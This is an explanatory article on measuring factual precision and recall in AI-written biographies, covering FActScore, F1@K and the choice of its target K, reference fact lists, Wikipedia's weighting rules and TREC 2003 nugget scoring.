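# Measuring factual recall and completeness alongside precision in AI-generated biographies

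## Why a biography can be accurate and still incomplete

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write a short biography of almost anyone. Since 2023 researchers have used these texts to test how reliably a model writes about facts, because biographies consist mostly of details one can look up, such as dates, jobs, relatives and prizes. A biography can contain false statements or leave out things the reader needed to know. Factual precision, which most published scores measure, is the share of statements in the biography that a trusted source confirms. Factual recall measures completeness, as the share of the facts belonging in the biography that appear there.

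*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) includes a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England that is far from complete, though someone checking it line by line would find little to object to. It covers the start of her reign, her parents, the annulment of their marriage, her removal from the line of succession and the accession of her half-brother Edward. It does not explain how Mary got back into the succession and took the throne, and it leaves out her marriage to Philip of Spain and her burning of Protestants.

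### Splitting the text and checking the pieces

Checking line by line turns out to be too coarse. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, the average sentence carried 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed confirmed and unconfirmed ones. Calling such a sentence false throws away what is right in it, and a label like "partly true" means different things to different checkers. So the evaluator first splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that carry one piece of information each. (Min and colleagues call them "atomic facts", an awkward name for statements that are often false.)

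One example is a sentence saying that the singer Ylona Garcia has appeared in television shows such as *ASAP* and two others. It splits into eight claims. Wikipedia supports four of them: that she has appeared in various shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, what the letters ASAP stand for, and that *ASAP* is a television show. It doesn't support the two claims that she appeared in the other shows. The annotators marked the last two claims, that each of those is a television show, as irrelevant because they only elaborate on something unsupported. With four of its eight claims supported, the sentence has a precision of 0.50.

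The example also shows a weakness of the procedure. If the splitter had not listed "is a TV show" three times, it would have produced five claims, three of them supported, and a precision of 0.60 for the same sentence. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that precision scores are sensitive to how text is split into claims.

Once a biography has been split into claims, each claim is checked against a source. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source "undebatably supports" it. All other claims count as unsupported, including true ones that the source doesn't cover. To find out how much this matters when the source is Wikipedia, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about a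 memoir that its author's Wikipedia article did not mention.

A later comparison, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It checked biographies from several versions of a small Llama model against both web search results and the subject's own Wikipedia article, and precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia. The two studies probably disagree partly because the 2023 annotators could read all of English Wikipedia, while the 2026 program searched 25-word windows of a single article. Either way, a claim marked "unsupported" is not necessarily false, and a precision score is hard to interpret without knowing which source was used.

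Human checking is slow and cost about $4 per biography at 2023 rates, so most evaluations now automate it. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which rebuilds the procedure with openly available models, describes the original automated version. A program splits the biography into sentences, and a language model, given a few worked examples, lists the atomic claims in each one. For every claim, a search tool fetches the five most relevant passages from a copy of Wikipedia. Another language model then reads the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the program counts the answers.

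### FActScore and its 2023 results

Most later work on biographies starts from FActScore, the method Min and colleagues built on this procedure. They drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The sample covers five levels of prominence and four regions of the world, so that it isn't made up only of celebrities. They prompted each system with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Freelance annotators corrected a machine's first attempt at splitting the answers into claims, and a second group labelled every claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant, using English Wikipedia as the source. For a tenth of the material, two annotators labelled the same text, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

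For one biography with T claims, of which S are supported, the calculation is a single division:

Factual precision: P = S / T

A system's FActScore is the average of P over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. Irrelevant claims still count toward T, so they lower the score. Every claim has equal weight, whether it concerns a discovery or a schoolteacher's name.

| System | Claims per biography | FActScore (%) |
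|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 71.5 |

InstructGPT was a predecessor of ChatGPT. PerplexityAI combined a language model with web search, and Min and colleagues point out that it could have scored 100 by copying the right Wikipedia article. Averages also don't show that ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure.

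Min and colleagues also found that, for all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than claims near the beginning. This is presumably because nationality and profession come first and appear most often in the training data, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Cutting biographies short can therefore raise a system's precision even though the remaining claims are no more accurate than before. Min and colleagues write that FActScore does not measure recall and that a system may score higher by producing fewer facts. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score.

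These results are from 2023 and describe systems long out of date. They are also hard to compare with newer figures, because changing the checker changes the scores, though it seems to have little effect on how the models rank. When Lage and Ostermann rescored existing biographies from ten models with their own pair of checking models, the models ranked in the same order as under Min and colleagues' ChatGPT-based checker, but GPT-4's score dropped from 73.1 to 50.1 on the same texts.

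The same caution applies to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for which OpenAI reused the FActScore prompts with its model o3 as the checker and the open web as the source. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from that card, 1.0% of the claims in gpt-5-thinking's biographies are wrong, against 5.7% for o3. Without web access, the figures are 3.7% and 24.2%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. These rates cover only the claims each model made, so a model that gave just three safe facts about each person would score very well.

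### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall come from the study of document search, where Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* introduces them as the two most basic measures of a search system. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. Either is easy to maximise alone. In lecture slides from the University of North Carolina, a system that returns one relevant document has a precision of 1.0 and a recall near zero, while a system that returns the entire collection has a recall of 1.0 and a precision near zero.

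For biographies, recall needs a list of reference facts, the true facts that a complete biography of this person should contain. If the list has N facts and the biography states or entails C of them, then:

Factual recall: R = C / N

The usual way to combine the two numbers is F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a reference list contains 20 facts about a scientist's life. Biography A makes five claims, all of them true and each matching a different fact on the list. Biography B makes 30 claims, of which 24 are true and six are false. Ten of the true claims match different facts on the list. The other 14 give details that aren't on the list, such as the street she lived on.

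| | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 5 | 30 |
| Supported claims | 5 | 24 |
| Reference facts covered, of 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

On precision alone A wins easily. It is also the biography that leaves out three quarters of what one should know about her.

The ordinary averages are close, at 0.625 for A and 0.65 for B. F1 is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of precision and recall, then takes the reciprocal of the result. For A, the reciprocals are 1/1.00 = 1 and 1/0.25 = 4, their average is 2.5, and F1 is 1/2.5 = 0.40. A small value has a large reciprocal, which dominates the average, so F1 can never exceed twice the smaller of the two values. For a biography with only one claim, which is correct and listed, the ordinary average is still 0.53, while F1 is 0.10.

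The formula also fixes how errors are weighed against omissions, in a way that may not suit an evaluator. If A gained five more claims, three from the list and two wrong, its precision would fall to 0.80, but its recall would rise to 0.40 and its F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.53. The higher F1 does not establish that adding three true statements about a person justifies adding two false ones.

F1 for biographies differs from the textbook version used in document search, where precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of relevant documents retrieved. Here precision counts all 24 of B's supported claims, while recall counts only the ten that are on the list of facts. Under a strict textbook definition, a claim would count as correct only if it was on the list, so B's precision would be 10/30 and its F1 would be 0.40, the same as A's. B therefore scores higher than A only because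 its 14 true but unlisted claims aren't counted as errors. That seems right for precision, which measures truth, but it also means that there is no penalty for padding a biography with true trivia.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured precision and recall on actual biographies, using the names from the FActScore set and reference facts they extracted from Wikipedia. All six models they tested had lower recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best of them, had 14.1% precision and 10.9% recall. Only the direction of this result is very informative, because a precision of 6% to 14% is far below what others have measured, even for the same small Llama model that Amatya and colleagues used. Something in the pipeline probably rejects many true claims. The direction also does not hold for every kind of text, since three of the six models had higher recall than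 precision on LongFact, a set of general knowledge questions.

In their results, one model's average F1 (4.0%) is lower than both its average precision (8.0%) and its average recall (5.0%). This is possible because the reported F1 is the average of each biography's F1, not the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall, which would lie between the two. A biography with decent precision and no recall has an F1 of zero, and enough of those can pull the average F1 below both of the other averages.

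Amatya and colleagues found a real example more extreme than A. They trained a Llama model with five published methods meant to make its answers more factual. One method, FAITH, shrank the average biography from 274 words to three. It had the highest precision in the comparison, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. It came last by a wide margin on the score that combined precision with a form of recall.

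### The missing denominator

Many evaluations measure only precision, even though a three-word biography can score well on it. The main reason is that evaluators can find the denominator of precision by splitting the text into claims and counting them. The denominator of recall is the number of facts the biography should have included, which can't be determined from the biography alone.

N is easier to determine in document search, because the collection is finite and a person could in principle mark every relevant document. The facts about a person's life have no such limit. The scientist's chair at a certain university is a fact about her, and so is the room number of her office. If N included every true statement about her, the recall of any biography would be close to zero, whereas if it included only the main facts, A might already be complete. Choosing N therefore requires a judgement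 about what a biography is for and how long it should be.

Evaluators have measured completeness in two ways. One is to set a target number of facts, K, and treat a biography as complete once it contains K supported claims, whichever claims they are. SAFE, an automated checking method from 2024, introduced this form of recall, which is combined with precision in a score called F1@K. The other is to list the specific facts a biography should include. In *LongWeave* (2025), for instance, a judge model receives the biography and a numbered list of target sentences, and marks whether the core fact of each sentence is present.

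A target number of facts is easy to set, and it works even for people for whom nobody has compiled a list of key facts. But it doesn't account for which facts a biography includes. A biography of Mary I could reach the target with facts about her childhood alone and never mention that she became queen. Checking it against a list of key facts would catch that omission, provided the list included her accession.

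## Scoring against a target number of facts

F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE in 2024, uses the same splitting and checking of facts as precision. Someone who has already calculated a FActScore therefore has every count needed and only has to choose K, the target number of facts. However, changing K can reverse the ranking of two biographies.

### The formula

For a biography with T claims, S of them supported, precision P is S / T as before. The target enters through recall:

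Recall@K: R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The special case for S = 0, which *FactCorrector* also includes, is necessary because a biography with no supported claims has a precision and recall of zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

Substituting S/T for P and S/K for R gives a shorter version. The product PR is S²/(TK), and the sum P + R is S(T + K)/(TK). Dividing the product by the sum leaves S/(T + K), so:

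F1@K = 2S / (T + K), if S is at most K

Once S passes K, recall stays at 1 and F1@K becomes 2P/(P + 1), which is the same as:

F1@K = 2S / (T + S), if S is at least K

When S equals K, both versions give the same score.

When S is no greater than the target K, this score is the standard F1 from document search, because precision and recall share the numerator S. K takes the place of the number of relevant documents in the collection.

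Once a biography has more supported claims than the target K, its score depends only on precision. With K = 32, a biography with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.89, and so does one with 400 out of 500.

The formula also limits a biography with fewer than K claims to a score of at most 2T/(T + K), which it reaches only if every claim is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer with ten claims, all supported. The answer's precision is 1, but with K = 32 its F1@K is 20/42, or 0.476.

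### How K affects the ranking

In the earlier example, biography A makes five claims about a scientist, all of them true, and biography B makes 30, of which 24 are true. With K = 6, A has a recall of 5/6 and scores 10/11, or 0.91. B has more than six supported claims, so its recall is 1 and its score is 48/54, or 0.89. With K = 32, A scores 10/37, or 0.27, and B scores 48/62, or 0.77.

| K | F1@K of A | F1@K of B |
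|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

A wins only if the evaluator thinks that six facts or fewer make a complete biography.

K matters here because A has higher precision while B has more supported claims. If one biography has both higher precision and more supported claims, it has the higher F1@K for any K. Checking for this first can make an argument about K unnecessary.

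The three systems from the 2023 FActScore study are a case of this. Multiplying each system's average number of claims by its average precision gives roughly 11 supported claims per biography for InstructGPT, 20 for ChatGPT and 29 for PerplexityAI, which is also their order on precision. With K = 32 they would score about 0.38, 0.61 and 0.80, and another K would change the scores but not the order. (This is a rough estimate, since it treats every biography as an average one.)

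### Choosing K

One option is to derive K from the texts being tested. *FactCorrector* sets K to their median number of claims. This avoids having to decide how long a biography should be, and it keeps the target within reach of the systems being compared. A biography with the median number of claims has T = K, so its precision, recall and F1@K are equal. Shorter biographies have an F1@K below their precision.

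The drawback is that K then depends on which systems the evaluator tested. If they all write sparse biographies, a sparse biography counts as complete. Adding one system that writes longer biographies can raise K and lower the scores of all the others, even though their texts haven't changed.

If the target is the median number of claims, a system gets no credit for supported claims beyond that number. Using the maximum instead avoids this, because no text can exceed the target and every additional true claim raises recall. But a single rambling answer can set the maximum and make nearly every other text look incomplete.

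The claim counts that Agnimo and colleagues report for three small models show how much these choices of K can differ. The median response had 19 claims for Llama 2 13B, 36 for Llama 2 7B and 39 for Mistral 7B, and the longest response from any of them had 67. A response with 19 claims, all true, would score 1.00 if K is the median for Llama 2 13B, 0.66 if K is the median for Mistral 7B, and 0.44 if K is the overall maximum.

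Many evaluators avoid this by fixing K in advance. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for false statements by language models, uses K = 32 for answers on general topics, and Agnimo and colleagues kept that number to follow the same procedure. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 for the same test and 64 for two others, LongFact and Factory. A fixed K makes scores comparable between studies if they also use the same splitter and checker.

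A fixed K still suits some questions better than others. Before further training, the Qwen2.5-14B model in Li and colleagues' study had a Recall@64 of 0.614 on LongFact and 0.239 on Factory. These scores correspond to an average of at least 39 supported claims per answer on LongFact, and about 15 on Factory if few answers there reached the target. The model may have known less about the subjects in Factory, or those questions may call for shorter answers, but Recall@K would be the same in either case.

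The remaining option is to set K separately for each person, for example in proportion to the number of claims in the person's Wikipedia article. This is the fairest choice in principle, since K is higher when there is more to say about the person. However, the length of a Wikipedia article also depends on how many editors took an interest. This option also loses most of the convenience of F1@K, because splitting an article into claims to count them is already much of the work of compiling a list of reference facts, and with a list one can check which facts the biography includes. A compromise that takes less work is to sort people into a few levels of prominence, as Min and colleagues did when they drew their sample, and use one K for each level.

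Whichever option an evaluator takes, K has to suit the splitter. If a second splitter divides A's five claims into ten smaller ones, A's precision is still 1, but its F1@32 rises from 0.27 to 0.48 although the biography is the same. Real splitters also differ. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, so 32 claims would take about seven sentences. Bang and colleagues keep only verifiable claims, and they get three from their example sentence about the flag of the Japanese empress. At that rate, 32 claims would take about eleven sentences.

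Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, also point out that it can be hard to choose a suitable K for a given use. An evaluator who chooses K after seeing the results can sometimes determine which system scores best. It is safer to fix K beforehand and report scores for a few other values as well.

### Heads of state and little-known athletes

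No single K suits a sample of people with very different amounts of documentation. Suppose reliable sources support only ten claims about an athlete who competed at one Olympic Games and then left public life. One system writes only those ten claims, while another adds twelve invented ones about her childhood, coach and later career.

The sample also includes a head of state, and sources support hundreds of claims about him. One system writes ten true claims, none about his life after his schooldays. Another covers his whole career in 65 claims, five of them false.

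| Biography | Supported claims | All claims | F1@10 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete, everything known | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Athlete, with inventions | 10 | 22 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Head of state, schooldays only | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Head of state, whole career | 60 | 65 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A target of K = 10 facts works for the athlete. Her complete biography gets full marks, and the one with invented facts loses more than a third of its score because of them. But for the head of state, an account of his schooldays scores higher than an account of his career.

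Setting K to 32 corrects the ranking for the head of state but causes a new problem for the athlete. The best possible biography of her now scores 0.48, the same as a biography of a head of state that never mentions his office. The twelve invented claims lower the score by 0.11 instead of 0.37. The average score over a sample also depends partly on how many obscure people it includes, so a low average could mean either that the systems left things out or that there was little to say.

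HalluLens's LongWiki test, which uses K = 32, reduces this problem through its choice of questions. A language model wrote the test's 250 prompts from sections of Wikipedia articles. Bang and colleagues sorted the articles into ten levels by a measure of importance and took 50 prompts from each of the top five, leaving out the more obscure subjects. They also had a model write a trial answer to each prompt and discarded prompts whose answers had fewer than four sentences.

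Even so, four sentences would probably fall short of this target. At 4.4 claims per sentence, they would contain about 18 claims, and the answer would score 0.72 if all 18 were true. Biography tests that deliberately include obscure people, as FActScore does, can't filter their subjects in this way, so a K taken from LongWiki is likely to be too high for many of those subjects.

### Results with K = 32

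Bang and colleagues ran 13 models on LongWiki, allowing each answer up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One large Llama model extracted the claims and checked them against passages from Wikipedia. The prompts cover general topics, such as the effects of a cyclone on the island of Réunion or the character of a villain in an Indonesian novel, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The results therefore show how the measure behaves rather than how well current systems write biographies. Five of the 13 models are enough to show the pattern, with all figures in percent:

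| Model | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.03 | 84.89 | 75.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.94 | 74.44 | 61.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.24 | 58.95 | 58.54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.97 | 65.03 | 58.50 |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.06 | 66.88 | 47.78 |

GPT-4o had the highest precision and the highest recall of all 13 models, so its first place probably doesn't depend on K. Claude Haiku had the second-highest precision and the second-lowest recall. Claude Sonnet made more supported claims but was wrong more often, and the two models' F1@32 scores differ by only 0.04 points. A lower K would probably have put Haiku ahead, since precision counts for more when most answers reach the target, and a higher K would probably have favoured Sonnet. Both models also refused 7% to 9% of the prompts.

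Haiku and Sonnet have nearly identical F1 scores, but they suit different uses. Haiku would be the better choice for a reference work, where a false date does real damage. An editor who checks every line anyway might prefer Sonnet's longer drafts.

The tie is also partly due to how the scores were averaged. Bang and colleagues, like Jafari and colleagues, calculated F1 for each answer and then averaged those scores. The harmonic mean of average precision and average recall would instead be 61.9 for Haiku and 60.7 for Sonnet.

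Mistral Nemo's answers had the lowest precision in the comparison, with more than 60% of their claims unsupported on average, yet its recall was higher than either Claude model's. Recall@K does not account for false claims, so a high score alone is not a reason to trust a text.

Agnimo and colleagues used LongWiki for a different purpose. They were testing 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, to find out whether any of them could predict which answers contain false statements, and they needed a quality score for each answer. They chose F1@32 and published its components for two sizes of the same older model, with about 2,000 responses from each:

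| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 35.5 | 19.2 |
| Precision | 0.367 | 0.418 |
| Recall@32 | 0.406 | 0.252 |
| F1@32 | 0.380 | 0.310 |

The larger model was more precise but scored lower on F1@32, because it made only about eight supported claims per response, compared with 13 for the smaller model. The ranking depends on the target number of facts, K. If every response matched its model's average, the larger model would score higher at any K up to 10.

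Agnimo and colleagues stopped the larger model's responses at 256 tokens, and 99.45% of them reached that limit. The smaller model's responses contained nearly twice as many claims, but its limit was probably higher, so the gap doesn't show that the larger model would produce fewer claims given the same space. With K = 32, a response with 19 claims can't score above 0.75 even if all of them are true. Before comparing F1@K across models, an evaluator should check that they all had the same length limit and that the limit leaves room for K claims.

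The same responses are rated quite differently by precision and by recall. Agnimo and colleagues counted a response as bad if its score was below 0.5. Of the larger model's 1,999 responses, 1,262 were bad by precision and 1,879 by Recall@32, so at least 617 passed on precision but failed on recall. The length limit probably explains much of this difference too, since a response needed 16 supported claims to pass on recall and the average response made only 19 claims.

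Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with several combinations of rewards. One rewarded the model only for making claims likely to be true, not for covering more facts. On LongWiki, training with that reward raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but lowered Recall@32 from 0.661 to 0.369 and F1@32 from 0.511 to 0.422.

*FactCorrector* rewrote the 183 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore set to remove errors. It reports relative gains, meaning the change in a score divided by the average of the old and new scores. With a Mixtral model doing the rewriting, the gains were 0.46 in precision, 0.33 in Recall@K and 0.41 in F1@K. For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gain of 0.33.

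Deleting a false claim raises precision but doesn't change the number of supported claims, so Recall@K stays the same. The gain in recall therefore means that the rewritten biographies contained more supported claims than the old ones, so the system must have replaced some errors with facts or added facts elsewhere. With a Granite model, precision rose by 0.26 and recall by only 0.10, which suggests more deleting and less replacing. In each case the same model did the rewriting and the checking, so the gains may be overstated.

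The choice of checker can change individual scores considerably. Agnimo and colleagues rescored their LongWiki responses using a Qwen model as the checker instead of a Llama model of similar size, with the same extracted claims and evidence. Responses from the two Llama 2 models stayed in nearly the same order by F1@32, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.93, but for responses from Mistral 7B the correlation was only 0.43. An average over many texts can still be reliable despite this noise, but it would be unwise to reject a particular biography because of its F1@32 alone.

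### Length penalties

A simpler way to discourage very short biographies is to lower the precision score of any text with few claims. The code that Min and colleagues released for FActScore includes this kind of length penalty, so anyone comparing FActScores from different papers should check whether each paper applied it and with what setting.

Penalties for short biographies can fail to discourage false claims, a weakness that F1@K avoids. The simplest such penalty multiplies precision by T/K whenever a biography has fewer than K claims. The score is then S/T × T/K = S/K, which is Recall@K. Adding a false claim lowers the precision and relaxes the penalty by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. If the penalty shrinks faster than this as the text gets longer, adding a false claim can raise the score.

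This happens because such a penalty depends on T, the total number of claims, true or false. F1@K calculates recall from S, the number of supported claims, so adding a false claim always lowers the score if S is above zero and stays the same.

### What the count leaves out

F1@K depends only on S, T and K, so it doesn't reflect any other differences between biographies. Most obviously, it doesn't identify the missing facts. A biography with a Recall@32 of 0.75 is eight supported claims short of the target, but the score doesn't show whether those eight should have been about the scientist's main discovery or her hobbies. Dejl and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason, since a system can't use it to find and repair the gaps in its own answer.

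Repetition can also inflate the score. Suppose a biography states each of A's five true claims six times in different words, and the splitter doesn't remove duplicates. It then has 30 supported claims out of 30 and an F1@32 of 0.97, well above B's 0.77, although a reader learns only five things. This example is extreme, but milder repetition is common in long answers, for instance when a closing paragraph sums up the career just described. An evaluator should therefore merge claims with the same meaning before counting.

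True claims that are not about the person can also count toward the target. A scientist's biography might say when her university was founded, how many people live in her home town and what her field studies. FActScore's annotators could label a claim irrelevant, which keeps it out of S, but the formula for F1@K has no such condition, so whether these claims count depends on the instructions to the checker.

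Trivial claims are harder to deal with, because they are true, distinct and about the right person. The scientist's list of 20 reference facts lets us measure their effect. With K = 20, the target count equals the length of the list. A scores 0.40 by either method. B scores 0.89 with the target count but only 0.62 with the list, which gives no credit for B's 14 minor details.

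## Deciding which facts about a person are worth mentioning

Someone has to choose which facts go on a list used to measure recall, because the number of true statements about a person is unlimited. For example, if the scientist was born in 1920, she was also alive in 1921. Whoever wrote the list of 20 facts about her left out the street she lived on, so a biography gets no credit for mentioning it.

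### What the list depends on

Which facts are worth mentioning depends mainly on what the reader wants to know. Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, list six facts that might answer "Who is Aaron Copland?": he was an American composer, wrote ballets and symphonies, was born in Brooklyn in 1900, was the son of a Jewish immigrant, was a communist, and was a civil rights advocate. Someone reading a concert programme could manage with the first two, while a historian of the McCarthy years would be more interested in his communism.

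The fifth also shows why the evaluator's choice of sources matters. Copland told Senator McCarthy's subcommittee in 1953 that he had never been a communist. Depending on the sources, the reference fact could be that he was a communist, that he supported communist causes, or that he faced questioning about communism. A biography that matches one version might not match another.

The number of facts on the list should depend on the length allowed for the biography. At the 4.4 claims per sentence that Min and colleagues counted, a three-sentence biography has room for about 13 claims, so even a perfect one would score poorly against a list of 50 facts. An evaluator can rank the facts once and cut off the ranking at different points for different lengths. This is imperfect because a short biography needs summary facts, such as "she wrote six novels", where a long one would give the titles.

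A list also needs a date. "She is the chief executive" may stop being true between the time the evaluator writes the list and the time a model answers the question. If the list includes a prize from last month, a model with older training data can't mention it without web access. Counting that as an omission makes sense if the test measures how useful the text is to a reader today, but not if it measures how well the model uses what it learned.

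Finally, the list must cover the right person. Hildebrandt and colleagues' system reduced the question "What is the Hague?" to the word "Hague" and returned facts about a British politician as well as the Dutch city. The prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a common name has the same problem, because a model could write an accurate biography of a namesake and match nothing on the list. Adding the person's profession to the prompt usually solves this, but evaluators should then remove the profession from the list, since the model no longer has to supply it.

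### Wikipedia's rules and four hard cases

Wikipedia has written rules for choosing which facts about a person to include. Under its neutrality policy, editors give each aspect of a subject "due weight", which means space in proportion to its treatment in reliable published sources. A separate policy on biographies of living persons adds stricter demands on sources and a presumption in favour of privacy.

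Under due weight, a regional teaching prize gets a line at most in a Nobel laureate's biography, because few sources about her will mention it. For a little-known schoolteacher, the same prize might be the main reason anyone wrote about him. An evaluator therefore can't decide which facts are worth mentioning by their type, for instance by putting every award on the list.

Private facts about living people need a stricter test than due weight. Wikipedia's editors include a full date of birth only if reliable sources have published it widely, or if a source connected to the person has published it in a way that suggests the person doesn't object. F1@K has no such test. If a public register confirms someone's home address, the address counts as a supported claim, and adding it raises the score of any biography with fewer supported claims than the target. Leaving the address off a reference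 list removes this reward but doesn't penalize biographies that include it. To discourage such claims, an evaluator needs a second list of facts that should not appear, and should report separately how many of them did.

Wikipedia usually covers a person who made the news only once in the article on the event, without a separate biography, if they otherwise keep a low profile and either the event was minor or their part in it was small or poorly documented. John Hinckley Jr. has his own article because his attempt to kill President Reagan was a significant event in which he had a large and well-documented role. A reference list for someone who made the news once should be short and mostly about the event. A target of 32 facts would lead a system to add details of the person's private life to reach that number.

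The hardest case is a biography that mentions a criminal charge but not the later acquittal. Every claim in it may be true, so its precision can be perfect, and the acquittal counts as only one of many missing facts when recall is measured. Yet the reader comes away believing, or at least suspecting, something false. Mentioning a famous paper but not its retraction has the same effect, as does mentioning an election victory but not the court ruling that annulled it. An omission is misleading if the missing fact would change what a reader concludes from the facts included.

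Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should seriously consider leaving out an accusation against someone who isn't a public figure unless a court has convicted that person. For public figures, editors include well-documented allegations, along with any denial. Editors also can't use court records alone to support statements about a living person. If newspapers reported a charge but not the later acquittal, an editor may have no usable source for the acquittal, and the fair solution is to omit both.

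These rules leave a lot to judgement. Careful editors can disagree about who counts as a public figure or which event was significant. They argue it out on the article's discussion page, but an evaluator has to decide before scoring anything. Due weight also reflects what the press chose to emphasise. If a trial filled the front pages and the verdict got a paragraph on page 12, an article that strictly followed the coverage would give more space to the trial than to the verdict. And since an online encyclopedia has few limits on length, its rules are less helpful for choosing the ten facts that belong in a short biography.

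### "Who is" questions at TREC 2003

The earliest formal answer came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares search systems. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a main task with three types of question: factoid, list and definition. The definition questions asked for an account of a person, an organisation or a thing, and many took the form "Who is X?"

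In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees explains the scoring method, which she first tried out on 25 questions and eight systems. For each question, an assessor read all the systems' answers and a definition by the question's author, then listed the "information nuggets". A nugget is a fact that the assessor can judge to be either present in an answer or absent from it. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning a good definition must include them. The rest became known as "okay" nuggets.

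For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets. The vital ones were his work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment. The okay ones were his campaigning on spinal cord injuries, his campaigning on human embryo research, and his autobiography. Superman, his most famous role, isn't on the list. The assessors had found their subjects by searching news articles, which presumably gave more attention to his 1995 riding accident than to a 1978 film.

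Recall was easy to calculate, but precision wasn't, because the assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. Voorhees illustrates the problem by asking how many facts are in a fragment about Reeve starring in a television remake of *Rear Window*. She based precision on length instead. Each nugget in the answer, vital or okay, adds 100 non-space characters to the answer's allowance, and precision falls once the answer exceeds that allowance.

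Suppose the answer key has V vital nuggets, and an answer of L characters contains v of them and a okay nuggets. The formula, which Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, set out in full, is equivalent to:

Recall: R = v / V

Precision: P = 100(v + a) / L, or 1 if L is below 100(v + a)

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1. A higher β weights recall more heavily. TREC used β = 5 in 2003 and β = 3 in 2004 and 2005. Voorhees calls 5 arbitrary, but it reflected how much the assessors cared about content and how crude the length measure was.

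"Okay" nuggets don't count towards recall. They only add to the length allowance, so that a system doesn't lose points for the space they take up.

Voorhees's example answer about Reeve contains two of the three vital nuggets and one okay nugget, so its recall is 2/3 and its allowance is 300 characters. It is only about 170 characters long, so its precision is 1 and F is 0.68. Padding it to 3,000 characters without adding a nugget would lower precision to 0.10 but F only to 0.55. If the padding included the third vital nugget, F would be 0.80, higher than the short answer's score.

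Hildebrandt and colleagues, who took part in the competition, report that a simple baseline scored 0.493 by returning up to 1,000 sentences containing the subject's name, with some repetition removed. It beat the entries from every group except the one that built the baseline. That group's best entry scored 0.555 with answers averaging 2,059 characters. Hildebrandt and colleagues' own system scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620.

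### How far the assessors disagreed

The division into vital and okay nuggets caused more trouble than the length allowance. For "What is Bausch & Lomb?", the official key listed the company's number of employees, its revenue and its presence in 50 countries as vital, but not its headquarters in Rochester, New York. Hildebrandt and colleagues thought Rochester mattered more than the 50 countries. They also pointed out that an answer with every okay nugget and no vital ones would score zero, although a reader would learn something from it.

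Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. Some answer keys had only one or two vital nuggets, so a single miss could reduce the score to zero. For the F-16 fighter plane, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974.

To test how much the results depended on the assessor, Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to label every nugget from the three years as vital or okay, then re-ranked all the competing systems using each person's labels. The new rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.88 to 0.92 with the official ones, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. Disagreement about what is vital therefore changed some systems' positions but left the overall order mostly intact. Results on single questions were much less stable. With one person's labels,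 29 of the 64 questions from 2004 had a median score of zero, and with another's, 49 did.

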